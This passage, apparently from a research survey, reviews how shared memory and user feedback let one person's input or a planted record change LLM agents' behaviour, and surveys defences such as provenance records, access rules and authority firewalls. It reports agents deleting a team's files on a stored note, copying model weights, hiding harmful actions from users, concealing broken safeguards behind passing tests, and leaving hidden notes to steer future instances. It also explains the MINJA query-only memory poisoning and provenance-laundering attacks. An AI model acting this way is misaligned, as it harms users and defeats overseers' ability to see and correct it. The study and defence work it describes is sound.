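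A developer could also ignore a thumbs-up until several independent users have approved similar answers to similar questions. This would stop a single account from teaching the model about an invented animal, but it would also discard a correction from the only specialist who noticed a mistake. Obscure subjects, where an attacker has the most influence, seldom attract several raters. One person with several accounts could also fake agreement. Even real agreement doesn't guarantee quality, since many real users liked GPT-4o's flattery.

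Discarding ratings on prompts that dictate the answer addresses the attack more directly. A program could look for answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt, but many honest requests, such as edits and translations, produce those too, and an attacker could paraphrase. A better check might compare the answer's probability under the full prompt with its probability when the model sees only the underlying question, *q*:

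log [π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *q*)]

If a false answer has a probability of 0.5 under the attacker's prompt and 0.001 for the plain question, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 6.2. A value this high means that the added instructions account for the answer, so a thumbs-up is poor evidence that the model should give it to other people. An honest user who pastes in a recent news report and asks about it would also produce high values. A developer might therefore exclude ratings with high values only when the answer makes a factual claim or contains code, and accept losing some useful feedback. Separating the underlying question from the rest of a prompt is also difficult, and Hilel and colleagues leave defences to future research.

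Developers have their last chance to catch a planted claim before release. General benchmarks are unlikely to help, because TinyMMLU scores stayed about the same even when the attack worked. A test has to cover the particular claim, and nobody can write questions about every possible falsehood. But an attacker has to put the claim into the feedback, so developers can use the feedback to choose the questions. Before each release, a program could extract the factual claims from highly rated answers, put plain questions about them to the old and new checkpoints, and send any changed answers to a person for checking. The questions should be both open and multiple-choice, because the two formats gave very different results. For code, existing security scanners can look for known flaws in the new model's output, regardless of the attacker's prompt.

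*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) uses a related comparison to protect a model's refusals during later training. The method records how the released model responds to harmful requests and how likely each refusal is, then checks whether a proposed update makes those refusals less likely. Every update is compared with the released model, so small changes cannot add up unnoticed. A similar record of factual answers would also flag legitimate changes, such as a new interest rate, so someone would still have to check each flagged change against an outside source.

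## How one colleague's conventions spread through an agent's shared memory

An agent with a shared memory can pass one user's input to another within minutes, without any training and even when nobody intends harm. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one user defines "last year" as the past twelve months. The agent then applies that definition to a later user's question and returns a patient count of 2 instead of 0.

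### How the definition reaches the later user

The experiments behind this example used EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital records by writing and running database code. After each request, the write step saves an entry containing the question, the background knowledge the agent used, and its solution code. In the example, the saved question includes the words "past 12 months", and the saved code selects patients admitted in that period.

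When another question arrives, the read step converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the four stored entries whose embeddings are most similar. A new question about last year's patients closely resembles the saved one, so the search is likely to return that entry. In the answer step, the model receives the new question with the four entries as worked examples and writes code modelled on them. If it copies the date filter, it counts patients from the past twelve months, and the later user sees only the resulting number.

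Each step worked as its designers intended. The entry was relevant, and its code had given the right answer before. *Always-On Agents* classifies stored items partly by whether they are evidence, preferences, policies or skills. In those terms, though, the agent had saved one user's preference as part of a skill.

Yang and colleagues also tested a simulated Slack workspace from the MURMUR framework, in which one agent manages channels and messages for several people. There, the write step adds every conversation to a single history, and the read step gives the agent the whole history. One user's convention can therefore reach the next user even if their requests have nothing in common.

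### Conventions about meaning, data and procedure

Some conventions change how the agent interprets a request. One hospital user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures counted. The next person to ask for the five most frequent lab tests doesn't mention cultures, but gets a list that includes them. In Slack, a user and the agent agree that the #general channel is only for official announcements. Someone else later asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general. The agent posts it in #random, where it reaches half as many people.

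Other conventions transform the data or the result. For example, one user wants the agent to report a patient's number of hospital visits only as "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard. When a colleague then asks how many visits another patient had, the agent answers "nonzero" instead of 1.

A convention can also govern how the agent carries out a task. When counting people's activity for one Slack user, the agent skips messages containing links because they are usually automated, and the user approves. When a later user asks for everyone's total message count, the agent skips those messages again and produces the wrong ranking. Yang and colleagues call these three types semantic, transformation and procedural contamination, and acknowledge that they overlap.

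### Contamination rates

The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand: 11 for MIMIC-III and 14 for eICU, which are public collections of critical-care records, and 9 for Slack. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, completed correctly with a clean memory, and ran each pair three times. The researchers compared the clinical answers with known correct ones, while in Slack GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had followed the earlier user's convention. These are the percentages of runs in which the convention changed the result:

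| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59.3 | 88.9 | 83.3 |
| Transformation | 68.9 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| Procedure | 44.4 | 63.6 | 66.7 |
| Overall | 59.6 | 70.7 | 57.4 |

In the clinical agent, a rule about meaning or rounding usually sits in one part of the saved entry, such as a filter or a function call, so it transfers whenever the agent reuses that entry. Yang and colleagues suggest that procedures transferred less often because they describe a whole way of working, which a single entry is less likely to capture. In Slack, the agent treated meanings and procedures from the dialogue as shared norms, while formatting rules rarely made a plain-text message wrong.

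These explanations are plausible, but the samples are small. Each type had only three conventions in Slack, so each Slack rate comes from at most 27 runs. The model also ran at temperature 0, where it chooses the most likely token at each step, so three trials of one pair are nearly repeats of the same test.

### How often this would happen in normal use

Because the researchers chose every pair so that contamination was possible, the rates do not measure what share of an ordinary team's requests would go wrong. The source interaction added a fifth entry to the clinical agent's memory, and the agent retrieved four of the five, so even a random choice would have included the new entry 80 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues say its retrieval was "expected by construction". They also chose later tasks for which the convention would give a wrong result.

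In normal use, the share of requests that go wrong is roughly a product of three quantities:

*r* × *k* × *h*

Let *r* be the share of requests for which the agent retrieves someone else's convention, *k* the share of those in which the convention is wrong for the current user, and *h* the share of those in which the wrong convention changes the answer. The experiment made *r* and *k* close to 1 and measured *h* at about 0.6. If *r* were 10 percent and *k* 20 percent in a real hospital, both made-up values, about 1.2 percent of requests (*r* × *k* × *h*) would go wrong, or six a day if the staff made 500 requests. The true *r* might rise as people add conventions to the memory, or stay low because a large store contains many other entries that match a question better.

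The experiment used only tasks that the agent already solved, so the shared memory could not improve any result. The experiment therefore cannot show whether sharing a memory does more harm than good overall.

The seriousness of the errors depends partly on whether anyone notices them. In eICU, 98 percent of the failures were confident wrong answers and 2 percent produced no answer. In MIMIC-III, 41 percent of the failures produced no answer. Its database has 17 tables, and a typical question needs two or three of them, so code altered by a convention was more likely to crash. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates shows that contamination produced a wrong answer with no visible error in about 69 percent of eICU runs and 35 percent of MIMIC-III runs. If people detect contamination through crashes, an agent that writes more reliable code could make it harder to detect.

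*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar silent error in software that keeps no memory of conversations. One agent registers a shared data-cleaning tool that writes dates with the year first. Another agent calls the tool expecting the month first, and the log shows only a successful call. In Wang's tests, planted preferences still affected every model probed ten turns later, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini corrected planted false facts. A model can check a fact against what it knows, but it usually has no such grounds for rejecting a preference. This evidence is weak. The Llama result comes from ten runs per condition, and Wang has withdrawn several of the paper's significance tests, one because the data from individual runs did not reproduce it.

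Harmless notes that an agent wrote itself can also mislead it. For example, an agent may correctly remember that a user does not want to confirm routine operations. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared agents in fresh sessions with and without memories of benign interactions. The memories caused leading models to act on high-stakes tasks without checking, endorse incorrect work, and hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. After working with users hurt by uncritical feedback, agents instead invented flaws in sound arguments. A filter for malicious content would remove nothing from such notes.

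### Cleaning entries before the agent stores them

Yang and colleagues tried to remove local conventions before they reached the shared memory. GPT-4o rewrote each interaction, keeping the basic request, the facts and the steps of the solution, and deleting one user's definitions, formats and working habits. If it could not separate the two safely, the agent stored nothing. After this cleaning, the percentages of contaminated runs were:

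| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 28 | 63 | 0 |
| Transformation | 47 | 7 | 7 |
| Procedure | 41 | 50 | 7 |
| Overall | 41 | 33 | 6 |

The cleaning reduced overall contamination from 57 to 6 percent in Slack, where the convention exists only as words in a conversation. The reduction was smaller in eICU (71 to 33 percent) and MIMIC-III (60 to 41 percent), because the clinical agent also saves code and the cleaning left most of that code unchanged.

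In one failed case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between the first and last readings and wanted the answer without a plus or minus sign. The agent saved code that subtracted the lowest of all the readings from the highest. The cleaning removed the user's request about the sign from the saved question, so the entry looked harmless. A later user asked for the ordinary change, and the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1. Removing the sign from −1 would give 1, so the saved code contained a programming mistake as well as the first user's preference.

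The saved code does more harm when the agent copies it more closely. Cleaning almost eliminated transformation errors in eICU but left them in 47 percent of MIMIC-III runs, although the conventions were similar. MIMIC-III's database is more complicated, so writing a new query is harder and the agent relied more on the saved one. A stricter cleaner could delete a rounding function or a date filter from the code. A procedure would be much harder to remove, because it can determine which tables the program joins, in what order, and what it counts at each stage.

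The cleaning may also work less well outside this experiment. The instructions to GPT-4o listed rounding, month-only dates, unique-only counting and "zero/nonzero" answers for removal, and all of these are among the test conventions. The instructions also included looking for phrases such as "for billing" and "for dashboard", which introduce many of those conventions. Real colleagues will have conventions that nobody listed, and may state them without any such phrase. Yang and colleagues report only contamination rates, so it is unclear how much useful experience the cleaning removed.

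One suggested fix is for the agent to write new code from a cleaned description of the task instead of reusing an old program. This would stop conventions from spreading through reused code, but the agent would lose some of the benefit of having solved the problem before. Other options are to recheck a memory entry before applying it to a different user, and to label each entry with its origin and scope.

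ShareMem, Hu and colleagues' system, replaces one user's choices with blanks when it moves a procedure into the shared memory. A shared entry for counting patients might tell the agent to look up how the current user defines "last year", and the agent would then search only that user's preferences. On VitaBench 2.0, which tests personalised help with deliveries, shopping and travel, ShareMem raised average success by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points over a memory with only the user's own history. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues did not choose tasks in which another person's convention would cause an error. A language model decides what to replace with a blank and could miss a convention buried in a procedure.

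If a bad entry gets into memory, deleting it may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from older ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing every skill descended from them as well recovered more, but not all. The survey also cites tests in which an agent recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it, so a user's guess can reach colleagues as a fact.

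### Planting a false record through ordinary questions

A user who wants to mislead colleagues can use the same path. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker can interact with the agent only by asking it questions. The attacker words the questions so that the agent itself produces misleading reasoning and saves it as an ordinary solved example. When another user asks a related question, the agent retrieves the example and applies the same reasoning.

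The attack placed its records in memory more than 95 percent of the time across the agents and datasets tested, and more than 70 percent of attacks succeeded on most datasets. These figures are higher than most rates of accidental contamination. The experiments are hard to compare, though, because Dong and colleagues designed their questions to cause a particular error, while Yang and colleagues used requests that an honest user might make.

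MINJA depends on users sharing a memory bank, so that a record from one person's session can be retrieved in anyone else's. The attacker also has to guess what other people will ask, and the agent has to retrieve the planted record as one of its examples. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) says the original tests largely used idealised or controlled conditions. As with the accidental cases, the success rates therefore don't show how often the attack would succeed in a large memory full of honest users' records.

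Content filters did not stop the planted records. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the plausible reasoning in the records. An instruction to look up data under a different reference, for instance, can be a legitimate task. The researchers recommend isolating users' memories, verifying each user's identity, managing memory more securely and filtering prompts better.

### Goals that one agent leaves for another

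In both kinds of case so far, people supply the misleading content, but an agent can also write its own goal into memory. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using pairs of sessions. In the first session, a system prompt gives the agent a harmful or unwanted goal, but the agent lacks the tool, permission or opportunity to act on it. In the second, the agent has a neutral prompt, an unrelated task from a user, and the means to carry out the goal. It receives only the stored memory from the first session.

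In one scenario, the first agent's prompt leads it to see a folder of team documents as a security risk that someone should delete. The agent is reviewing files in read-only mode, and its copy of the project doesn't include the folder. It saves a note about the folder to memory. A later agent, which has permission to delete files, finds the folder while saving some changes for a user. It follows the note and deletes the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

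Das and colleagues built 20 such scenarios and tested 11 models, running each combination eight times. When the prompt stated the goal explicitly, the later agent carried it out in 58 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 21 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 85 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures leave out Claude Fable 5, because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. When both sessions had neutral prompts, the agents never pursued the harmful goal.

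Other prompts described only what the agent valued and how it behaved, without naming the harmful action or telling it to save anything for later. The later agent still took the harmful action in 18 percent of runs, and every model did so in at least one scenario. But some of these prompts contained a strong hint. The prompt for an agent that was meant to end up cheating on an impossible programming task included the sentence "You keep working notes on what an environment permits". This makes the agent much more likely to write a useful note, even though it doesn't instruct the agent to pass on a goal.

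The notes could affect behaviour for a long time. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. Eight involved tasks that added many new notes, and in five of those the later agent acted on the goal about as often after 100 sessions as at the start. The three exceptions were the most harmful scenarios. In one, which involved copying a model's weights to an outside computer, the agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning, and later agents stopped following the note.

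A goal could also pass to a model that would rarely have left such a note itself. In the weight-copying scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when it had also written the note, and in five when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. Overall, the later agent did not tell the user about the harmful action in 53 percent of the successful runs with an explicit goal.

Checking each note before storage reduced the problem but did not end it, because some notes looked like ordinary policies or lessons. Removing the memory tool reduced it further, but some agents wrote their goals in ordinary project files instead. A record of origin would be of limited help, because it would correctly show that the operator's own agent had written the note.

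Das and colleagues claim only that this can happen. They used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, and built every second session so that the agent could act. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents would leave harmful goals in memory. The experiments also don't show that a goal acquired in training would pass through memory the same way as one written in a prompt. But if two customers' agents shared a memory, an instruction in one customer's system prompt could evidently affect the other's results without appearing in the other's prompt.

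### Whether values could spread between instances

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that memory could make a rare and dangerous value common. Most values that an instance (one running copy of a model) might adopt during a task give it no reason to influence other instances. Values about the long-term future do, because later instances can help bring that future about. An instance with such values is therefore especially likely to leave notes encouraging others to adopt them. Many of these values are dangerous, because gaining power would also help achieve them.

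The essay's example is an AI that dislikes some aspect of how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing important about this, but occasionally it writes a persuasive note to future instances in a memory that people cannot read. If enough instances adopt and strengthen the concern, it might eventually motivate them to try to take control from the developer. Tests before release could miss this because the concern would appear rarely or not at all at that point. Evaluators could fill a test memory with invented notes, but they would struggle to reproduce months of instances reading and adding to one another's notes.

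*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that an agent might pick up a narrow goal from its work, broaden it by reflecting on it, and then save the result where other instances will read it. The essay also notes that some chatbot personas have already spread indirectly, by persuading users to share prompts that bring out the same persona in other people's conversations.

Experiments now support parts of the argument. Das and colleagues show that a model given only values can write a note that makes a neutral agent do something harmful. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed a self-spreading idea in one agent's system prompt. That agent passed it to others in ordinary messages, and agents wrote it into files that remained after their working context was cleared. In some simulations the idea changed the whole group's goal. It did not spread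 to agents explicitly warned about such ideas. Das and colleagues did not test such a warning against stored notes, which an agent may trust more because they seem to come from its own past.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the first goal or value. Evidence for the full argument would have to show an ordinary agent developing a long-term value during its work and recording it without prompting. Later instances would then have to adopt the value, rather than just carry out one stored instruction, and the value would have to become more common over time. Neither study shows all of this. Redwood Research itself calls the risk "currently speculative" and says it knows of no clear concrete example.

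Das and colleagues cite several incidents outside their experiments that come closer. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for future instances of itself. OpenAI's models wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own work, including instructions to conceal mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used a package registry as a message board, and later agents built on the notes left there. These incidents show agents using stored text to influence later work without a researcher having told them to, but not a long-term value becoming more common from one instance to the next.

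A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that power-seeking values are the ones that would spread. The commenter argues that training puts models under stronger pressure than the selection of text notes does, so if training has not produced such values, memory probably won't either. The commenter expects sloppy work and tricks for passing tests to spread first, because they bring benefits sooner. A reply argues that deployment differs from training because an agent's work has lasting effects, so an agent that expects later instances to continue its project has more reason to consider what goals those instances will have.

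Recent results give each side some support. *The Memory Trap* found mostly the mundane faults that the commenter predicted, such as unchecked actions and misleading tests. But in their search, Das and colleagues found notes that made neutral agents take harmful actions and often hide them. This is some evidence against the commenter's doubt that even a determined search could find notes that made current models scheme, although a single harmful action is much less than a lasting plan to gain power.

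If every session loads a note that promotes a harmful value from shared memory, the note can influence thousands of instances without anyone copying it, but each of those instances also has a chance to object. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of recognising and disabling the note in each session, the note would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 sessions. This assumes that the sessions are independent and that most instances still disapprove of the value. If instances came to share the value, they might stop reporting the note.

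Redwood Research suggests checking an agent's actions with another copy of the same model that has no access to the shared memory. Notes in that memory could not persuade this copy, but it would also lack the memory's legitimate lessons and might misjudge actions that depend on them.

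## Recording who taught an agent what

When the hospital agent answers 2 instead of 0, the later user sees only the number. An investigator can trace that answer to a colleague's definition of "last year" only if the agent recorded the source of each memory entry as it saved it.

### What an entry has to record

Tracing an entry's effect takes six facts. In the patient example they would be:

| Fact | Patient example | Use to an investigator |
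|---|---|---|
| Author | The second user | Shows whom to ask about the meaning |
| Deployment layer | A user's message, not the operator's system prompt | Shows whose conversations the instruction could govern |
| Time | When the agent saved the exchange | Rules out all earlier answers |
| Conditions | "Last year" means twelve months, for this query only | Shows that the entry did not fit the later request |
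| Sources | The message and the exchange it belonged to | Leads back to the original words |
| Uses | Every later answer for which the model received the entry | Leads to other people with wrong answers |

Existing designs record several kinds of provenance for each memory entry. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) records each entry's creation time, the user who contributed it, the agents that produced it and the resources they used, such as databases. These fields cannot change afterwards. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) records an entry's owner, who may see it, and the sources and older entries it came from. It also links the entry to later actions that relied on it.

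Neither design has a dedicated field for the conditions under which an entry held, though that field would have helped most in the patient example. It is also the hardest to fill in. The agent can get the author from the login system and the time from the clock, but a user who defines "last year" may not say whether the definition covers one query or all their work. The agent would have to ask, or assume the narrowest reading.

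A record of who taught an agent something can name the wrong person. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, describe a memory service for several agents. They found that one user's context contaminated another's when several trials ran at once with an agent's identifier in place of the user's. Their service now works out the user's identity centrally, starting with any identifier attached to the request.

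### From a wrong answer back to a message

Suppose the hospital agent has since condensed its notes on counting patients into a summary, with the instruction to count admissions from the past twelve months. The investigator starts from the log entry for the wrong answer, which records that the model received this summary. The summary lists two exchanges as its sources. In the first, a user asked for last year's patients and got the count for the calendar year. The second contains the message that defined "last year" as the past twelve months, along with its author and time. To confirm the cause, the investigator rebuilds the summary without the second exchange and asks the question again.

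The investigator can also follow the same links forwards from the message to find any other summary or saved program that came from it, and then the answers that used them.

If the summary does not list its sources, the record shows only that the agent wrote it, not which user supplied the definition. The investigator can search older messages for "twelve months", but will miss a user who wrote "since this time last year", and cannot tell which of two users with similar definitions influenced the summary. Deleting the summary corrects the next answer, but the original exchange stays in memory, and the agent may include it in its next summary.

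*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a memory that prevents this break. It keeps the full history in an unchangeable log, divided into pages of about 1,000 tokens. When a page is full, the system writes summaries of it and stores the page's identifier with each one, so every summary has a source. A page can hold several messages, so someone still has to read the page to find the right message.

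Wang and colleagues' software follows such a trail automatically before an agent acts. In their example, a poisoned document produces a memory entry, which the agent then summarises. The software traces the summary back to the document and lowers the summary's trust score. An entry needs a score of 0.30 out of 1 to support an answer and 0.85 to support a high-risk action. An entry with a poisoned ancestor can never support a high-risk action.

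The system succeeded in 95.0 percent of 2,700 synthetic tasks, but chose exactly the right response (such as allowing the action, blocking it or hiding part of the content) in only 72.7 percent. The benchmark supplied the labels for untrusted and private sources, and the memory started afresh for each task. The results therefore show how useful a complete record can be, but not whether an agent could keep one through months of work.

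### Untrusted text that becomes the agent's own note

When an agent summarises a source, the summary can keep the content but lose the reason to distrust it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this provenance laundering. In the paper's example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up a monitor. The agent saves this as the user's workflow, so in a later task the instruction appears to come from the user's own history. A filter for suspicious wording misses it because the agent's rewriting has removed that wording.

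Their remedy is a "non-amplification firewall", which applies one rule: a derived claim may never have more authority than its least trusted source. For a claim *q* supported by observations *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on:

authority(*q*) ≤ min authority(*o*ᵢ)

Authority has six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Suppose one sentence in a note records a supplier's preference for bank transfers and an account number. The user mentioned the preference, but the number came from a web page, so the number has only external authority. A payment requires a user-confirmed source, so the firewall stops it until the user confirms the account. Writing in the note that the user has confirmed it does not raise the number's authority, because the firewall reads labels that the platform maintains and the agent cannot edit.

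Xu and colleagues tested the firewall on 30 synthetic attacks and 12 legitimate actions, with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. Without a defence, 93 percent of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. A prompt filter made no difference. A content filter reduced the rate to 20 percent but also blocked half the legitimate actions. The firewall stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action.

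In another set of tests, a smaller model wrote the memories. Only 8 percent of attacks succeeded immediately, but 99 percent of the memories presented external text as user history or something similar. A low rate of immediate success is therefore poor evidence that a memory is sound.

The firewall's perfect score follows largely from its design, because a fixed program compares labels and the labels were correct. When the researchers forged 10 percent of the confirmations, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded. When they removed 20 percent of the provenance labels, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81 percent of legitimate actions.

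The tests also did not cover memory that several customers share. The levels of authority are insufficient there because "user history" does not identify the user. The firewall accepts a confirmation only for the same user and the same target, and a shared memory would need to treat ordinary history just as strictly. Even then, the rule would limit only how much an entry can authorise, which would not address the problem in the patient example, where the second user was a trustworthy source whose definition was wrong for someone else.

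### Charging entries for a doubtful origin

The firewall decides whether an entry can authorise an action. Origin can also help decide whether the entry stays in memory at all. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built such a memory, called CURATOR, for agents on small devices, where storage is scarce. It gives each entry *m* a score:

ρ(*m*) = [*V*(*m*) − λ*H*(*m*)] / *b*(*m*)

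*V* estimates how useful the entry will be, *H* estimates how harmful it will be, and *b* is its size in bytes. The constant λ sets the weight given to harm. *H* includes a penalty for doubtful origin, which depends on whether the entry came from outside, from another agent or from the agent itself, how often later sessions have reinforced it, and how much it resembles an injected instruction. In a hypothetical example with λ set to 1, a planted entry with a usefulness of 0.6 and a harm of 0.9 scores below zero, while an equally useful entry with a harm of 0.1 scores above zero. The penalty is necessary because attackers write entries to look useful, so a system that scored entries on usefulness alone would keep them.

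The researchers gave a fixed model, Qwen2.5-3B, sequences of tasks in which later ones conflicted with earlier ones, and planted between two and fifteen poisoned entries in its memory. The penalty for origin cut the attack success rate from about 80% (75% with four planted entries) to zero at every number of entries tested. Removing only this penalty brought the rate back to 75% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 60.5% to 60.4%, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the attacks. On a real network of two robot-arm controllers and a hub, it reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 64% to about 3%.

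When attackers could forge an entry's origin so that it seemed to be the agent's own, their success rate rose to 0.30 with fifteen planted entries. That is still well below 0.75, because the score also depends on wording. But an attacker who knew the scoring rule could also make the wording less like an instruction, and Wu and colleagues report no test of an attacker who does both.

An honest colleague's convention would probably pass, since its origin is genuine and it need not look like an injected instruction. The other part of *H* penalizes entries that are very specific and far from the agent's current work, which may help with honest but outdated notes. On tasks that such notes could spoil, accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.42, though results varied widely between runs. The definition of "last year" would still be hard to catch because it closely resembles the requests it spoils.

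### Naming the owner

A record of origin helps an agent only if the agent takes it into account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tests this with login details, which clearly belong to one person. If an agent saves Alice's password while working for her and finds it while working for Bob, it may act in her account. Bob's task will often fail and Alice's account may change, even though nobody has attacked the system.

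The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and pooled 763 of their past logins in one memory. In the main configuration, the agent retrieved another user's login for 84.7 percent of the apps it needed, but it rarely used one. DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in none of 60 runs with ordinary notes, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

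The researchers then removed the user's own login for one app and put another person's working login in its place. They changed only how the memory described it. These are the numbers of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the wrong account:

| Description in memory | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
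| Record with an owner tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus a warning about other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence without an owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence that names the owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across seven models and two sets of tasks, naming the owner in the sentence reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Putting the same name in a tag at the end of the line barely helped Sonnet. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own logins also helped little, reducing Sonnet's misuse from 31 to 25 runs. So a complete provenance record can still have little effect if the agent sees it in the wrong form. When the memory was correct, naming owners in sentences slightly reduced task completion, by three to five tasks per model.

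The high rates come from a deliberately risky setting. When the researchers restored the user's own login beside the other person's, misuse fell to one run for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet. But ordinary tests could miss misuse when it occurs. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of those runs, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

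Naming the wrong owner removed much of the protection. When the sentence named the current user as the owner of the other person's login, DeepSeek misused the login in 13 runs and Sonnet in 19. Software also could not reliably add the names later. A language model with a list of all the users identified the owners of 69 percent of unlabelled notes, but none of the owners when the username was a phone number. Both results support recording the owner from the login session when a note is saved.

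### Sharing methods and keeping preferences personal

Owner labels work less well for preferences. Hu and colleagues designed ShareMem to keep preferences personal, but in a variant that also retrieved other users' labelled preferences, agents sometimes applied those preferences despite instructions in the prompt not to.

To measure this, the researchers examined the variant's failed tasks in which the agent had received other people's preferences. On VitaBench 2.0, the agent had clearly applied someone else's preference, and failed because of it, in 235 of 6,809 failures (3.5 percent). On MemoryCode the figure was 166 of 4,904 (3.4 percent), though it reached 10.7 percent for Gemma 4-26B. These are shares of failures, so the shares of all tasks would be lower. A language model judged each failure three times, and a case counted only if all three judgements agreed. Accepting two out of three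 would raise the MemoryCode figure to 5.5 percent.

Labels may protect logins better because a password obviously belongs to one person, whereas a colleague's naming convention could plausibly suit anyone's code.

The benefit of sharing depends on what the user's own memory already contains. On the web-navigation test Mind2Web, Qwen 3.6-27B gained 4.1 percentage points from shared methods when its users had no experience of the website in question. The gain fell to 1.3 points when users had such experience for about half the tasks, and vanished when they had it for nearly all. The quality of the source also mattered. Replacing human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, some of them unsuccessful, lowered ShareMem's score by 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 for separate user memories. This is a good reason to record whether a method in a shared memory came from a person or from an agent's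 attempt.

Merging entries improves the results but makes it harder to trace where an entry came from. In one MemoryCode test with 20 users, ShareMem condensed everything it shared into a single entry, while a version that only added entries ended with 493. The single entry scored 71.7 out of 100, compared with 68.6 for the larger set. But a full list of the single entry's sources might name most of the 20 users. To find out whose contribution mattered, an investigator would have to rebuild the entry without each of them in turn.

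### What access rules block

Access rules are the most established control on shared memory. In the system of Rezazadeh and colleagues, an administrator sets which agents each user may use and which resources each agent may reach. An agent *a* working for user *u* may read an entry *m* only if two conditions hold:

*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*)

An agent can read an entry only if its user may use every agent that helped create the entry and the agent itself may access every resource that went into it. An agent without access to the payroll database therefore can't read a note that drew on it. The system checks current permissions at each reading, so an employee who loses access to a database after changing jobs also loses access to old entries that drew on it.

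Wang and colleagues extend such limits to summaries. Normally, only agents allowed to read all of a derived entry's sources can read the entry, much as the firewall gives a claim only as much authority as its weakest source. When the researchers removed the permission filter, the system did more useful work, but every unauthorised read attempted in the tests succeeded.

All three users in the patient example work with the same agent and the same database, so the second user's definition meets both of Rezazadeh and colleagues' conditions. Neither condition depends on the new question, the entry's meaning or who contributed it, although the system records the contributor. Designers can add further filters on reading, including one that compares the new request with the conditions under which an entry applies, but only if the entry records those conditions. *Governed Collaborative Memory as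 Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that rules about who may read and write do not determine which memories should become shared and influence behaviour.

Lum and Zhang likewise state that their guarantee covers who can see an entry, not whether the entry is sound. Their service exposed no private entries in 450 trials, provided it had identified the user correctly. Some products do not enforce the limits they record. Neo4j's product documentation page *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that storing a user identifier with an entry does not automatically restrict every search, and that one search function accepts a session identifier but ignores it.

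People may also want an agent to delete the input it has saved from them. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) argues that a deployed shared memory needs to get users' consent before sharing their experience, and to let them inspect and delete what it learned from them. Source links make deletion more thorough because they show which summaries also need rebuilding, but they also record who said what. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories on 91 long conversations among several people, with 2,218 hidden checks of whether the agent was useful, respected access limits and forgot what people had asked it to delete. These three aims consistently conflicted across the models and memory designs tested.

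## Limiting how much one person can change a shared model

Access rules and source links work on memory entries, which a program can find, hide or delete. What a model learns in its weights isn't stored as a separate entry, so the developer has to limit each person's influence while the model is training. Google does this for Gboard, its Android keyboard, whose language models suggest words and correct typing. These models are tiny compared with a chat assistant's, but they learn from what millions of people type, and Google publishes how strict its limits are.

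### How Gboard learns from many phones

Gboard uses federated learning, in which many devices train one model while their data stay under their owners' control. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe a version that keeps the typed text on the phone. In each round, the server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered network. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's typing and calculates the update Δ, which is the change in every weight. It then clips the update, shrinking it if its overall size ‖Δ‖ exceeds a fixed limit *C*:

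Δ′ = Δ × min(1, *C* / ‖Δ‖)

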